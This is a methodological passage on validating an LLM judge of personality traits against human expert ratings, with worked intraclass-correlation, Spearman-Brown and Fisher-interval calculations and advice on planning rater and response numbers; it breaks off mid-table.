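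Izawa and colleagues used three raters and ten pairs of responses for each of six personas. In each pair, the judge had scored one response over 80 and the other between 10 and 30. They included only responses with high coherence scores, so that raters could not tell the two apart by garbled text. They also randomised the order of the pairs and which response appeared on the left. The raters agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time, ranging from 86.7% for "evil" to 100% for "passionate". The figures for single personas are rough, because a rater who agrees on nine pairs out of ten could have a true agreement rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

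These percentages can't be read like correlations, because guessing would already give 50% and the pairs are the easiest that the scale allows. They also provide no evidence about the middle of the scale, since no rater saw a response from there. The judge in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study would still have got its 91% if all its scores between 20 and 70 had been shuffled at random.

A rough calculation shows how little accuracy the test requires. Suppose readers' impressions of a response scatter around the judge's score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The chance that a reader puts two responses in the same order as the judge is then

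P = Φ( gap / (s√2) )

where the gap is the difference between the two judge scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 30, which is very poor accuracy on a 100-point scale, readers would agree with the judge on 92% of pairs scored 15 and 75. For pairs scored 45 and 55, they would agree on only 59%.

Scores near the middle of the scale matter in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' own work, because they build their vectors from responses that score above 50 and track the share of responses that reach 50 during training. Yet their validation contains no responses near that threshold. A test on extreme pairs is still worth running first, because it takes little time and a judge that fails it needs no further study.

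### Testing the judge as a filter

When researchers need the judge only to pick out strong examples of a trait, and don't use its exact scores, the validation can test that decision directly, as Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) did in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They asked a model to respond to everyday situations as a character with a particular trait, such as joyful or miserable. A judge scored each response on a scale from 0 to 100, with the trait at one end and its opposite at the other. The researchers kept only responses that scored strongly towards the trait in the prompt, and discarded everything from 30 to 70.

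The human check used 100 responses from ten randomly chosen trait scales. The sample included responses that the filter had kept, some from the middle of the scale, and some that had come out as the opposite of what the prompt asked for. For each response, four people chose between the scale's two opposite traits or answered "hard to tell", without knowing the prompt's trait or the judge's score. The most common answer counted as the human verdict.

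Geng and colleagues report that the filter kept 82% of the responses in which people saw the intended trait (recall). Of the responses it kept, people saw the intended trait in 79% (precision), found 15% ambiguous, and saw the opposite trait in 6%. The filter also kept 37% of the responses in which people did not see the intended trait.

Together these rates imply that people saw the intended trait in a little over 60% of the sample, which is the precision that keeping every response would have given. The filter raised precision to 79%, a useful improvement but much less than the 91% figure suggests. The 15% are especially informative because the judge scored these responses as strong, yet people could not match them to a trait. Izawa and colleagues' study could not have produced this result because its raters had to choose one of two texts.

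The individual annotators agreed with each other on 76% of the responses and with the judge on 73%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. The annotators were colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, not personality experts.

### Using other models to pick a representative sample

A small random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck. Metric Match, the method that Unell and colleagues propose, uses scores from other models to make this less likely. It has five steps:

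1. The judge and several other models score every response.
2. The researcher computes the judge's correlation with each of the other models on the full set and averages the results. Suppose the average is 0.62.
3. The researcher draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the experts have time for, and computes the same average for each.
4. The experts rate the subset whose average is closest to 0.62. A subset with 0.61 would beat one with 0.48 or 0.75.
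5. The judge's correlation with the experts on that subset is the estimate for the full set.

The method works if subsets that show typical agreement between models also show typical agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judge models on 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts. On average, its estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than estimates from random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. It also did better than drawing equal numbers of items at each judge score.

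The gain is an average over many repetitions, though, and a researcher runs the validation once. In single trials, Metric Match came closer to the truth than a random subset only 53.8% of the time. It helped most with very small samples. With 50 responses and the intraclass correlation as the measure, it came closer in slightly less than half of the single trials. None of the test data concerned personality, and a researcher can't know in advance how much the method will help with a new dataset. In a study of several traits, the best subset for warmth may also be a poor one for deference.

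### Collecting the ratings

Once the sample is fixed, the aim is to give the human raters and the LLM judge the same task and to show the raters nothing else. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. **Use the same rubric and scale for people and the judge.** Both should also see the same amount of text. If raters read the whole conversation and the judge reads only the last reply, they may disagree for that reason alone. Even the numbering should match. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had judges score summaries on the same five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7, and found that the numbering itself biases their scores.

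2. **Hide where each response came from.** Raters should not know which model wrote it, what the prompt or steering setting was, or what the judge and the other raters thought. As its subtitle puts it, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that people's evaluations of language models "reflect expectations more than performance", which is a good reason to remove model names from the text as well. The raters who checked that study's judge knew the general aims of the project but had seen neither the judge's scores nor any other data.

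3. **Shuffle the responses separately for each rater.** Raters get tired, and they compare each response with the one before. If everyone reads the responses in the same order, these effects fall on the same responses every time and look like agreement. Grouping responses by condition would also give the conditions away. The judge should score each response in a fresh conversation, so that earlier responses can't influence it.

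4. **Word some statements in reverse.** Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Contreras's raters saw either a statement that the response had a trait or one that it lacked it, chosen at random for each response and rater. On a scale from 1 to 5, one converts a reversed rating by subtracting it from 6. Suppose a response deserves a 3 for warmth and a rater leans half a point towards agreement. The ordinary wording gives 3.5, and the reversed wording gives 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. The leaning no longer raises the average, although it adds noise to the single ratings.

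5. **Keep practice examples out of the test.** Contreras's raters began with two practice responses and received feedback on them. Later they rated one response with a known answer, as a check on their attention, and he left these check responses out of the 300. The same rule applies to examples in the judge's prompt.

It is safer to take the "known answers" for practice and checks from experts who do not take part in the main rating. Contreras took his from responses on which the judges agreed. Excluding raters who got these wrong would have favored people who agree with the judges, making the validation partly circular. He only monitored accuracy, however, and restricting the analysis to the more accurate raters made no meaningful difference.

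### Which scale to use

Scales from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 100 are both common, and the choice affects how well LLM judges agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The students completed the scales in random order and saw the items in a new order each time. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, calculated so that a constant difference between the two lowers it.

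| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

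The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But its lead over 0 to 100 is small, and each benchmark contributes only 25 items, so the ranking could easily change with another sample. The study also allowed fractions on every scale, so it compared numeric ranges rather than numbers of categories, and provides no evidence that five whole-number options are better than a hundred. None of the items concerned personality, and the most similar ones, the open-ended answers, did best on the scale from 0 to 10.

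The last row also shows how a wide spread can raise agreement. Agreement is below 0.6 on half of the benchmarks but 0.853 on all items together, because items with large, obvious differences dominate the total.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the three scales, after converting them to the same range. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for open-ended answers. So on subjective material, the choice of scale affects a judge's scores even after conversion. A researcher who plans to report scores from 0 to 100 should have the experts rate on that scale too, even if 0 to 5 would give a slightly better correlation.

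## Expert agreement and the number of ratings needed

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much the experts' ratings depend on the responses rather than on who rated them. Researchers can also compute it on a small pilot to work out how many experts the full study needs. The number of responses needed depends on how precisely they want to estimate the judge's correlation with the experts.

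### An intraclass correlation worked by hand

Suppose three experts rate five responses for "outgoing" on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Response | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| **Mean** | **2.80** | **3.80** | **2.80** | **3.13** |

The experts ranked the responses in nearly the same order, but Expert 2 was more lenient, averaging a point higher than each of the others. Only some forms of the ICC count this difference as disagreement.

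The calculation starts from three mean squares, which separate the differences between responses, the differences between experts, and the remaining noise. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, give the formulas. With n responses and k experts:

MS(responses) = k · Σ(response mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1)

MS(experts) = n · Σ(expert mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)

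MS(noise) = Σ(rating − response mean − expert mean + overall mean)² / [(n − 1)(k − 1)]

The response means differ from 3.13 by −1.80, −0.80, 0.20, 0.87 and 1.53. The squares of these differences sum to 7.02, so MS(responses) = 3 × 7.02/4 = 5.27. The expert means differ from 3.13 by −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The squares of these differences sum to 0.67, so MS(experts) = 5 × 0.67/2 = 1.67.

The noise is what remains of each rating after subtracting the response's mean and the expert's leniency. For Expert 1's rating of response A, this is 1 − 1.33 − 2.80 + 3.13 = 0. The remainders are all 0 for A, B and C, because the experts differ on those responses only in that Expert 2 rates each one point higher. The remainders are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67 for response D, and −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67 for response E. Their squares sum to 1.33, so MS(noise) = 1.33/8 = 0.17.

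The mean squares yield three variances:

- noise: 0.17
- real differences between responses: (5.27 − 0.17)/3 = 1.70
- differences in leniency between experts: (1.67 − 0.17)/5 = 0.30

Each ICC is the variance between responses as a share of a total, and the forms differ in what the total includes:

ICC(3,1) = 1.70 / (1.70 + 0.17) = 0.91

ICC(2,1) = 1.70 / (1.70 + 0.30 + 0.17) = 0.78

ICC(2,3) = 1.70 / [1.70 + (0.30 + 0.17)/3] = 0.92

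Unlike ICC(3,1), both ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,3) count differences in the experts' leniency as error. ICC(2,3) describes the mean of the three experts' ratings, in which the variance from leniency and the variance from noise each fall to a third. Noise here includes real differences of opinion about a particular response, which cannot be separated from random error when each expert rates each response only once.

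Five responses illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real estimate. The standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 runs from 0.64 to 0.99, and a common approximate interval for the 0.78 runs from about 0.2 to 0.97. The second interval is so wide because three experts are too few to show reliably how much experts in general differ in leniency. Adding more responses would not fix this. Mondal and colleagues simulated studies with 20 to 100 participants and two to eight raters. When leniency varied at least as much as the noise, no method gave an average interval narrower than 0.2 at a true ICC of 0.7. In the example, leniency varies 1.8 times as much as the noise. Most published reliability studies have a ratio below 1, so the problem is usually milder.

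### Which form to report

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, give guidelines for choosing among six forms of the intraclass correlation, and this report uses their notation. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used. The choice usually depends on who rated what, whether exact values matter, and whether the standard is one rating or a mean.

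| Design and use | Form |
|---|---|
| Different raters for different responses, as with most crowd workers | ICC(1,1) or ICC(1,k) |
| The same experts rate everything, and the exact scores matter | ICC(2,1) or ICC(2,k) |
| The same experts rate everything, and only the association matters | ICC(3,1) or ICC(3,k) |

The second number is 1 if the standard is a single expert's rating and k if it is the mean of k experts' ratings. A validation that compares a judge with the mean of three experts' ratings should therefore report the reliability of that mean. Reporting the single-expert reliability as well lets readers work out what the reliability would have been with a different number of experts.

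A lenient expert who rates every response raises all the mean scores equally, which affects an average error or a cut-off but not a Pearson correlation. ICC(3,1) is the right formula for a correlation, even when the experts are a sample, because it measures how consistently they order the responses. Some texts, such as *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, reserve it for studies in which the chosen raters are the only ones of interest. Validations rarely fit that description, since their purpose is to learn how experts in general would rate.

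Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing all three single-rating forms of the ICC to check whether raters differ systematically. If the three values are close, the raters do not differ systematically. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), they do, and ICC(1,1) is misleading. In the example, ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) are 0.77, 0.78 and 0.91, which shows that Expert 2's ratings differ systematically. For the essay scores, the three forms were identical on every topic, which suggests that no rater was systematically more lenient. But the single-rating values ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 across topics in the test data, so raters who agree well on one set of questions may agree poorly on another.

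### "Good" and "moderate" are conventions

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* lists Koo and Li's widely used labels for ICCs: "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* uses a different set, in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "fair" and everything above 0.74 is "excellent". An ICC of 0.78 is therefore "good" in the first set and "excellent" in the second, while 0.45 is "poor" in the first and "fair" in the second.

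The labels also don't show which form of ICC was used. By Koo and Li's bands, the same 15 ratings from the three experts in the example have "excellent" reliability by ICC(3,1) and "good" reliability by ICC(2,1). An ICC also depends on how much the responses differ, as does the correlation between judge and experts. If the spread of the responses were half as large, their variance would fall from 1.70 to 0.425, and ICC(2,1) would drop from 0.78 to 0.48, which is "poor", even though the experts would be rating as well as before.

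### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

The mean squares above require every expert to rate every response. In practice, experts skip responses or drop out, and crowd workers usually rate only a few each. Krippendorff's alpha works with missing ratings because it uses any response with at least two ratings. It also has versions for unordered categories and ordered scales. A statistical model with separate terms for responses and raters can also estimate an ICC from incomplete ratings, but alpha is simpler.

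Alpha has the same structure as weighted kappa:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, with each response weighted by its number of ratings. D(chance) is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. For the 15 ratings, D(observed) is 0.93 and D(chance) is 3.68, so α = 1 − 0.93/3.68 = 0.75. This is close to ICC(1,1) and ICC(2,1) because all three count differences in raters' leniency as disagreement.

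If Expert 3 had skipped response D, alpha would rise to 0.82 because the most disputed rating in the table would be missing. Researchers should therefore check which ratings are missing, since experts may skip the responses they find hardest to rate.

Squared differences treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal alpha instead measures the distance between two scores by how many ratings lie between them. The choice may make little difference on a five-point scale. In the pilot for *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), crowd workers rated how creative and how recognisable drawings were. Ordinal alpha was 0.31 for creativity and 0.41 for recognisability, compared with one-way ICCs of 0.33 and 0.42.

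Alpha measures the reliability of single ratings, so a low alpha is no reason to reject a standard that averages scores from many raters. In the full PainterBench study, the alpha for creativity was only 0.25, yet the mean of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80.

### How many raters

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability of one:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

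If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the mean of three has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. To find the number of raters for a target reliability, one solves for k:

k = ρₖ(1 − ρ₁) / [ρ₁(1 − ρₖ)]

For a target of 0.80 this is (0.80 × 0.60)/(0.40 × 0.20) = 6. The table gives other cases, rounded up to whole raters.

| Reliability of one rater | Mean of three | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
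|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the target reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the number of raters needed in most rows. A clearer rubric and more practice are often cheaper than adding raters, since raising the reliability of a single expert from 0.40 to 0.60 halves the number needed to reach 0.80. The formula assumes that extra raters are as reliable as the existing ones and that their errors are independent.

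#### PainterBench's allocation rule

Researchers don't know the reliability of one rater before they collect any ratings, so Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender first had raters score a pilot batch of 30 drawings. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.75, for which the formula for the number of raters simplifies to k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up, where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater. The pilot estimate of ρ₁ for creativity was 0.33, which would have meant seven raters.

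But an ICC estimated from 30 drawings could easily be too high, so they applied the rule to its lower 95% confidence bound. They found this bound by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling 30 drawings from the batch with replacement and recomputing the ICC each time. The bound was 0.21 for creativity, which required 12 raters, and 0.29 for recognisability, which required eight. They collected 12 ratings for both.

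Their caution paid off. A reliability of 0.80 for 12 raters implies about 0.25 for one, well below the pilot's 0.33. With seven raters the reliability would have been about 0.70, short of the target. (The 0.80 comes from a form of the ICC that ignores leniency, so the shortfall might have been slightly larger.)

The target came from Koo and Li's threshold for "good" reliability, so the size of the study depended on a convention about what counts as "good". If the threshold had been 0.80, the same rule would have required 16 raters and, for 3,000 drawings, 48,000 ratings per question instead of 36,000.

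#### SCRIBE's rater curve

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, asked 921 people to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly properties such as movement or pleasantness apply to particular words. People saw the word alone or in a sentence written to weaken or strengthen the property. For "bus" and movement, the sentences were "The bus was parked at the station" and "The bus sped down the highway".

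| Word shown | One rater | Mean of eight | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 14 |
| In a weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 25 |
| In a strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 29 |

It would be natural to conclude that context makes people less consistent, but for the strengthening sentences that is wrong. The noise variance in the mean of eight ratings was 0.35 with these sentences and 0.36 without any, so people were about equally noisy. What changed was the spread. The sentences raised the average rating from 3.23 to 4.23 and reduced the standard deviation across items from 1.47 to 1.07. With smaller differences to detect, the same noise does more damage. (The weakening sentences had a smaller spread too, but also more noise, at 0.45.)

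Experts might reach a reliability of 0.80 on a pilot with varied responses but a much lower one on an assistant's ordinary responses, so the pilot should use the same kind of sample as the main study.

### How many responses

The precision of a correlation depends mainly on the number of responses. Fisher's interval is the usual way to calculate it. A correlation can't go above 1, so its sampling errors are lopsided, and the method first converts it to a scale on which they are roughly symmetrical:

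z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of responses, so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). The formula r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts its endpoints back to correlations.

For r = 0.70 and 50 responses, z is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96/√47 = 0.286. The interval therefore runs from 0.581 to 1.153 in z, which converts to 0.52 to 0.82 in r. The table gives the interval if the observed correlation equals the true one, with its width in brackets.

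| Responses | True value 0.5 | True value 0.7 | True value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 (0.70) | 0.37 to 0.87 (0.50) | 0.76 to 0.96 (0.20) |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 (0.43) | 0.52 to 0.82 (0.30) | 0.83 to 0.94 (0.11) |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 (0.30) | 0.58 to 0.79 (0.20) | 0.85 to 0.93 (0.08) |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 (0.21) | 0.62 to 0.76 (0.14) | 0.87 to 0.92 (0.05) |

With 20 responses, a judge whose true correlation with expert ratings is 0.7 could easily appear mediocre or excellent. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many responses. The interval calculation assumes that the judge's and experts' scores both roughly follow a bell curve. If most scores are near one end of the scale, a bootstrap over responses is safer.

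*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade et al., 2026) shows the danger of small samples. Two people rated each of 12 consultations between a physician and a patient, some recorded in medical students' training sessions and some generated by language models. The researchers then compared the mean ratings with a judge's scores. The Pearson correlation for coherence was 0.76 and statistically significant, but with only 12 consultations its Fisher interval runs from 0.33 to 0.93. The ICC between the human raters was −0.04, which means that two ratings of the same consultation were no more alike than ratings of different ones. A judge is unlikely to agree closely with ratings that are mostly noise, so the 0.76 may well be luck. The Spearman correlation was only 0.45, which suggests that one or two unusual consultations produced much of the Pearson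 figure. Bonzi and colleagues describe the agreement as limited.

### Which cases are independent

The n in Fisher's formula is the number of responses, because the formula assumes that each case adds separate evidence. Three experts who rate 50 responses produce 150 ratings, but the judge has still scored only 50 responses. If it scores one of them wrongly, pairing that score with each expert's rating counts the same mistake three times. Entering 150 instead of 50 would narrow the interval for a correlation of 0.70 from 0.52–0.82 to 0.61–0.77 without any new evidence about the judge.

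Even the number of responses can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Responses to the question "How would you spend a free Saturday?" resemble each other because they share a subject and offer the same opportunities to sound outgoing. If the judge gives too much credit for any mention of a party, it will probably make that mistake on many responses to a question about parties. A steering experiment such as Feng and colleagues', which uses the same twenty questions at every steering strength, produces many groups of related responses.

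A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. With m responses per question, the effective number of responses is

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same question. It is exact for an average and only a guide for a correlation. Suppose a researcher has 200 responses, ten for each of 20 questions, and ρ is 0.3. The effective number is 200/3.7, or about 54, and the interval is about as wide as the one for 50 responses in the table.

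A bootstrap over questions is the better method at the analysis stage. It draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each question drawn, and computes the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) follow the same principle in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, where their significance test for comparing translation systems keeps all the segments of a document together. A bootstrap over ten questions would be unreliable, so it is better to collect responses to many questions from the start. Responses from the same model can also resemble each other, so a study of several models should check whether leaving one out changes the result.

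### More responses or more raters

With a fixed number of ratings, a researcher can have a few raters score each of many responses or many raters score each of a few responses. Published advice conflicts on which is better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few to detect a difference between two models. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then used them to simulate ratings from humans, from a model that matched people as well as possible, and from a slightly worse model. When they measured the models by mean absolute error, it took at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference, even with 1,000 items.

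Riley and colleagues recommend a single rating per item. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems, and looked at how often a repeated study would rank the systems the same way. Rating n documents once each gave a more stable ranking than rating half as many twice each.

The studies differ mainly in what they measure. Even within Homan and colleagues' study, more raters per item helped when the statistic was mean absolute error, but more items helped when it was "wins", the share of items on which one model is closer to the human mean than the other. A small shift in the human mean always changes the size of an error but rarely changes which model is closer.

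Neither study applies directly to validating a trait judge. Homan and colleagues compared two models, and their simulation increased the number of responses per item from each model along with the number of raters, so part of the benefit came from averaging out the models' noise. Riley and colleagues ranked whole systems, where averaging reduces the effect of errors on single documents, and they compared only one rating with two.

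#### Raters have habits

Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as if it came from a new person, although a strict rater is strict on every item. In a follow-up by the same group, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings in two ways. One kept each rater's ratings together across items, and the other drew raters separately for each item.

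Drawing raters afresh, which ignores their individual habits, made the results look more certain than they were. In a data set of 350 conversations that all 123 raters labelled for safety, the p-value for a difference in accuracy at 5,000 ratings was 0.019 with raters drawn afresh and 0.045 when their habits were kept. In a set of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings with raters drawn afresh and 2,500 when their habits were kept.

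Habits also changed the best number of raters. For the mean absolute error, the best number rose from 40 to 100 per conversation and from 9 to 20 per comment. For accuracy, which compares only the most common answers, it stayed at one per comment. These numbers are specific to the data sets and to a test in which the worse model gave random answers 30% of the time. The more useful finding is that additional raters help most with statistics that depend on the exact human mean.

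#### The choice for a trait judge

Researchers can calculate the trade-off for a correlation. Suppose they can collect 300 ratings, a single expert's reliability is 0.40, and the judge would correlate at 0.80 with the mean of an unlimited number of experts. Noise in the expert mean lowers the expected correlation to 0.80 × √ρₖ, where ρₖ is the reliability of the mean of k experts.

| Raters per response | Responses | Reliability of the mean | Expected correlation | 95% interval |
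|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.59 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| 12 | 25 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.89 |

More raters give a higher correlation but a less precise one. Even when divided by √ρₖ to undo the effect of the noise, the interval widens from 0.27 with one rater to 0.28 with three, 0.32 with six and 0.40 with twelve. Three raters are therefore almost as efficient as one, and they are the better choice because the researcher can't measure reliability with only one rating per response.

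Noise in the experts' ratings, however, inflates the mean absolute error. If one expert's ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, even a perfect judge will appear to be wrong by 0.64 points on average when compared with a single expert, by 0.37 when compared with the average of three, and by 0.18 with the average of twelve. Adding responses makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this inflation. A researcher who wants to report the judge's error needs more raters, or must at least estimate how much of the measured error is due to noise in the ratings.

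Estimates of the judge's leniency have a similar limit. In the worked example, the variance in leniency between experts was 0.30, so the average leniency of a panel of three has a standard error of √(0.30/3) = 0.32 points. If the judge scores a third of a point higher than the panel, a different panel of three might have scored as high as the judge. Adding more responses would not reduce this error, because the same three experts would rate them.

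### Planning a study of one trait

The order of decisions matters, because the number of raters depends on the pilot and the number of responses depends on the statistic.

1. Choose the main statistic and the precision required. Suppose the researcher expects a correlation of about 0.7 and wants an interval no wider than about 0.2. From the table, this takes about 100 independent responses.

2. Run a pilot with at least three experts and 30 responses, chosen in the same way as those for the main study. Compute ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), and discuss any large difference in leniency before going on. If the rubric changes after the pilot, its ratings can't count towards the main study.

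3. Bootstrap the lower confidence bound of the single-expert reliability and apply the Spearman–Brown formula to it. If the estimate is 0.50 and the bound is 0.40, a target of 0.80 requires six experts. A researcher who can find only three should accept a reliability that may be as low as 0.67, or improve the rubric and repeat the pilot.

4. Allow for responses to the same question. With two responses per question and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 100 responses become 130, from 65 questions.

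5. Calculate the work. Six experts and 130 responses make 780 ratings. At two minutes each this is 26 hours, or 4 hours and 20 minutes per expert. If it is too much, one should normally cut raters before responses when the main result is a correlation, but keep at least three.

6. Assign the ratings. Ideally every expert rates every response. If that is impossible, the same experts should rate all the responses to a given question. Riley and colleagues found that this kind of grouping made rankings much more stable, about twice as stable in one of their two data sets. They also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work and, more weakly, converting each rater's scores to a common mean and spread. That conversion removes differences in leniency, so it suits a correlation but not a study of exact scores.

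7. Fix these numbers before comparing the judge with the experts, so that a disappointing correlation can't become a reason to collect more ratings and a pleasing one a reason to stop.

### Planning a study of ten traits

The precision of each trait's correlation depends on the number of responses rated for that trait, not on the total across traits. If 200 responses are divided evenly among ten traits, each trait has only 20. Similarly, if three experts rate every response, 60 ratings per trait cover only 20 responses.

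Such small samples also make a judge seem more accurate on some traits than others when it is equally accurate on all of them. If a judge has a true correlation of 0.7 on each of ten traits, and is tested on 20 separate responses per trait, the lowest of the ten measured correlations is expected to be about 0.46 and the highest about 0.85. A researcher might conclude that the judge rates warmth well and deference poorly, when it is equally good at both. With 100 responses per trait, the expected range is about 0.61 to 0.77.

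If the experts rate the same responses on all ten traits, the results for each trait are based on the full sample, though they all share any peculiarities of that sample. The responses must vary enough on every trait, which the researcher can check in the pilot. Rating ten traits one after another may let a general impression of the response influence each score, so rating one trait per session is safer.

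The number of experts needed can differ by trait. Kumar and colleagues' experts had kappas of 0.77 for practical advice and 0.29 for "Interpretations". Kappa with squared weights is close to ICC(2,1), so these values can be used in the Spearman–Brown formula. For a reliability of 0.80, practical advice would need two experts and "Interpretations" ten. A simple solution is to use the larger number for every trait, as PainterBench did for its two questions. With ten traits this becomes expensive, so it makes more sense to add experts only for the difficult traits, or to drop a trait on which trained experts still barely agree.

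A claim that the judge works on every trait needs wider intervals. If ten 95% intervals were independent, the chance that at least one misses the true value would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Using 99.5% intervals lowers that chance to about 5%, but keeping them as narrow as the 95% intervals requires about twice as many responses.

If six experts rate the same 130 responses on ten traits instead of one, they will give 7,800 ratings. At one minute per rating, since the experts already know the responses, this takes 130 hours, or nearly 22 hours per expert. If only 52 hours of expert time are available, the researcher can validate four traits properly or collect fewer ratings per trait for all ten. Validating four is usually better, and the other six can wait until the experts have more time.

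## Comparing the judge with the experts trait by trait

The researcher compares the judge's scores with the expert ratings separately for each trait, using measures of both association and agreement.

### The statistics to report

Three experts rated five responses for "outgoing" in the worked example above. Suppose the judge scores the same responses 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5.

| Response | Expert mean | Judge | Difference |
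|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 2 | +0.67 |
| B | 2.33 | 2 | −0.33 |
| C | 3.33 | 4 | +0.67 |
| D | 4.00 | 5 | +1.00 |
| E | 4.67 | 5 | +0.33 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 0.95. The judge is more lenient than the experts, with an average difference of +0.47 points. The expert mean and the judge, treated as two raters, have an ICC(2,1) of 0.90. This measure counts leniency as disagreement.

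The ICC also falls when a judge avoids the ends of the scale, an error that the other three statistics may not show. If the judge's scores have the same average as the experts' but spread only half as widely, both correlations can be 1 and the average difference 0, but the ICC is only about 0.80.

Each of these figures needs a 95% interval. With five responses, the interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.38 to almost 1, and the interval for the average difference runs from −0.16 to 1.09, so the judge might not be lenient at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations of small evaluations in which most bootstrap intervals for averages were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. A t interval is a simple alternative for the average difference. The simulations did not cover correlations, but a bootstrap interval for a correlation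 from 30 responses calls for similar caution.

Reading the responses on which the judge and the experts differ most can also show why they differ. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), models explained in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. For "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Trained raters gave this explanation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer had not said so explicitly. The judge was applying a more literal standard than the raters, which a correlation alone would not have revealed. If researchers change the rubric after reading such cases, they need to validate the new version on new responses.

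### Why pooling traits gives a false result

Pooling all the traits gives one correlation from a much larger sample, but it doesn't show how well the judge agrees with the experts on each trait. In this example, the experts and the judge score four responses on two traits.

| Response | Warmth, experts | Warmth, judge | Dismissiveness, experts | Dismissiveness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
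| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
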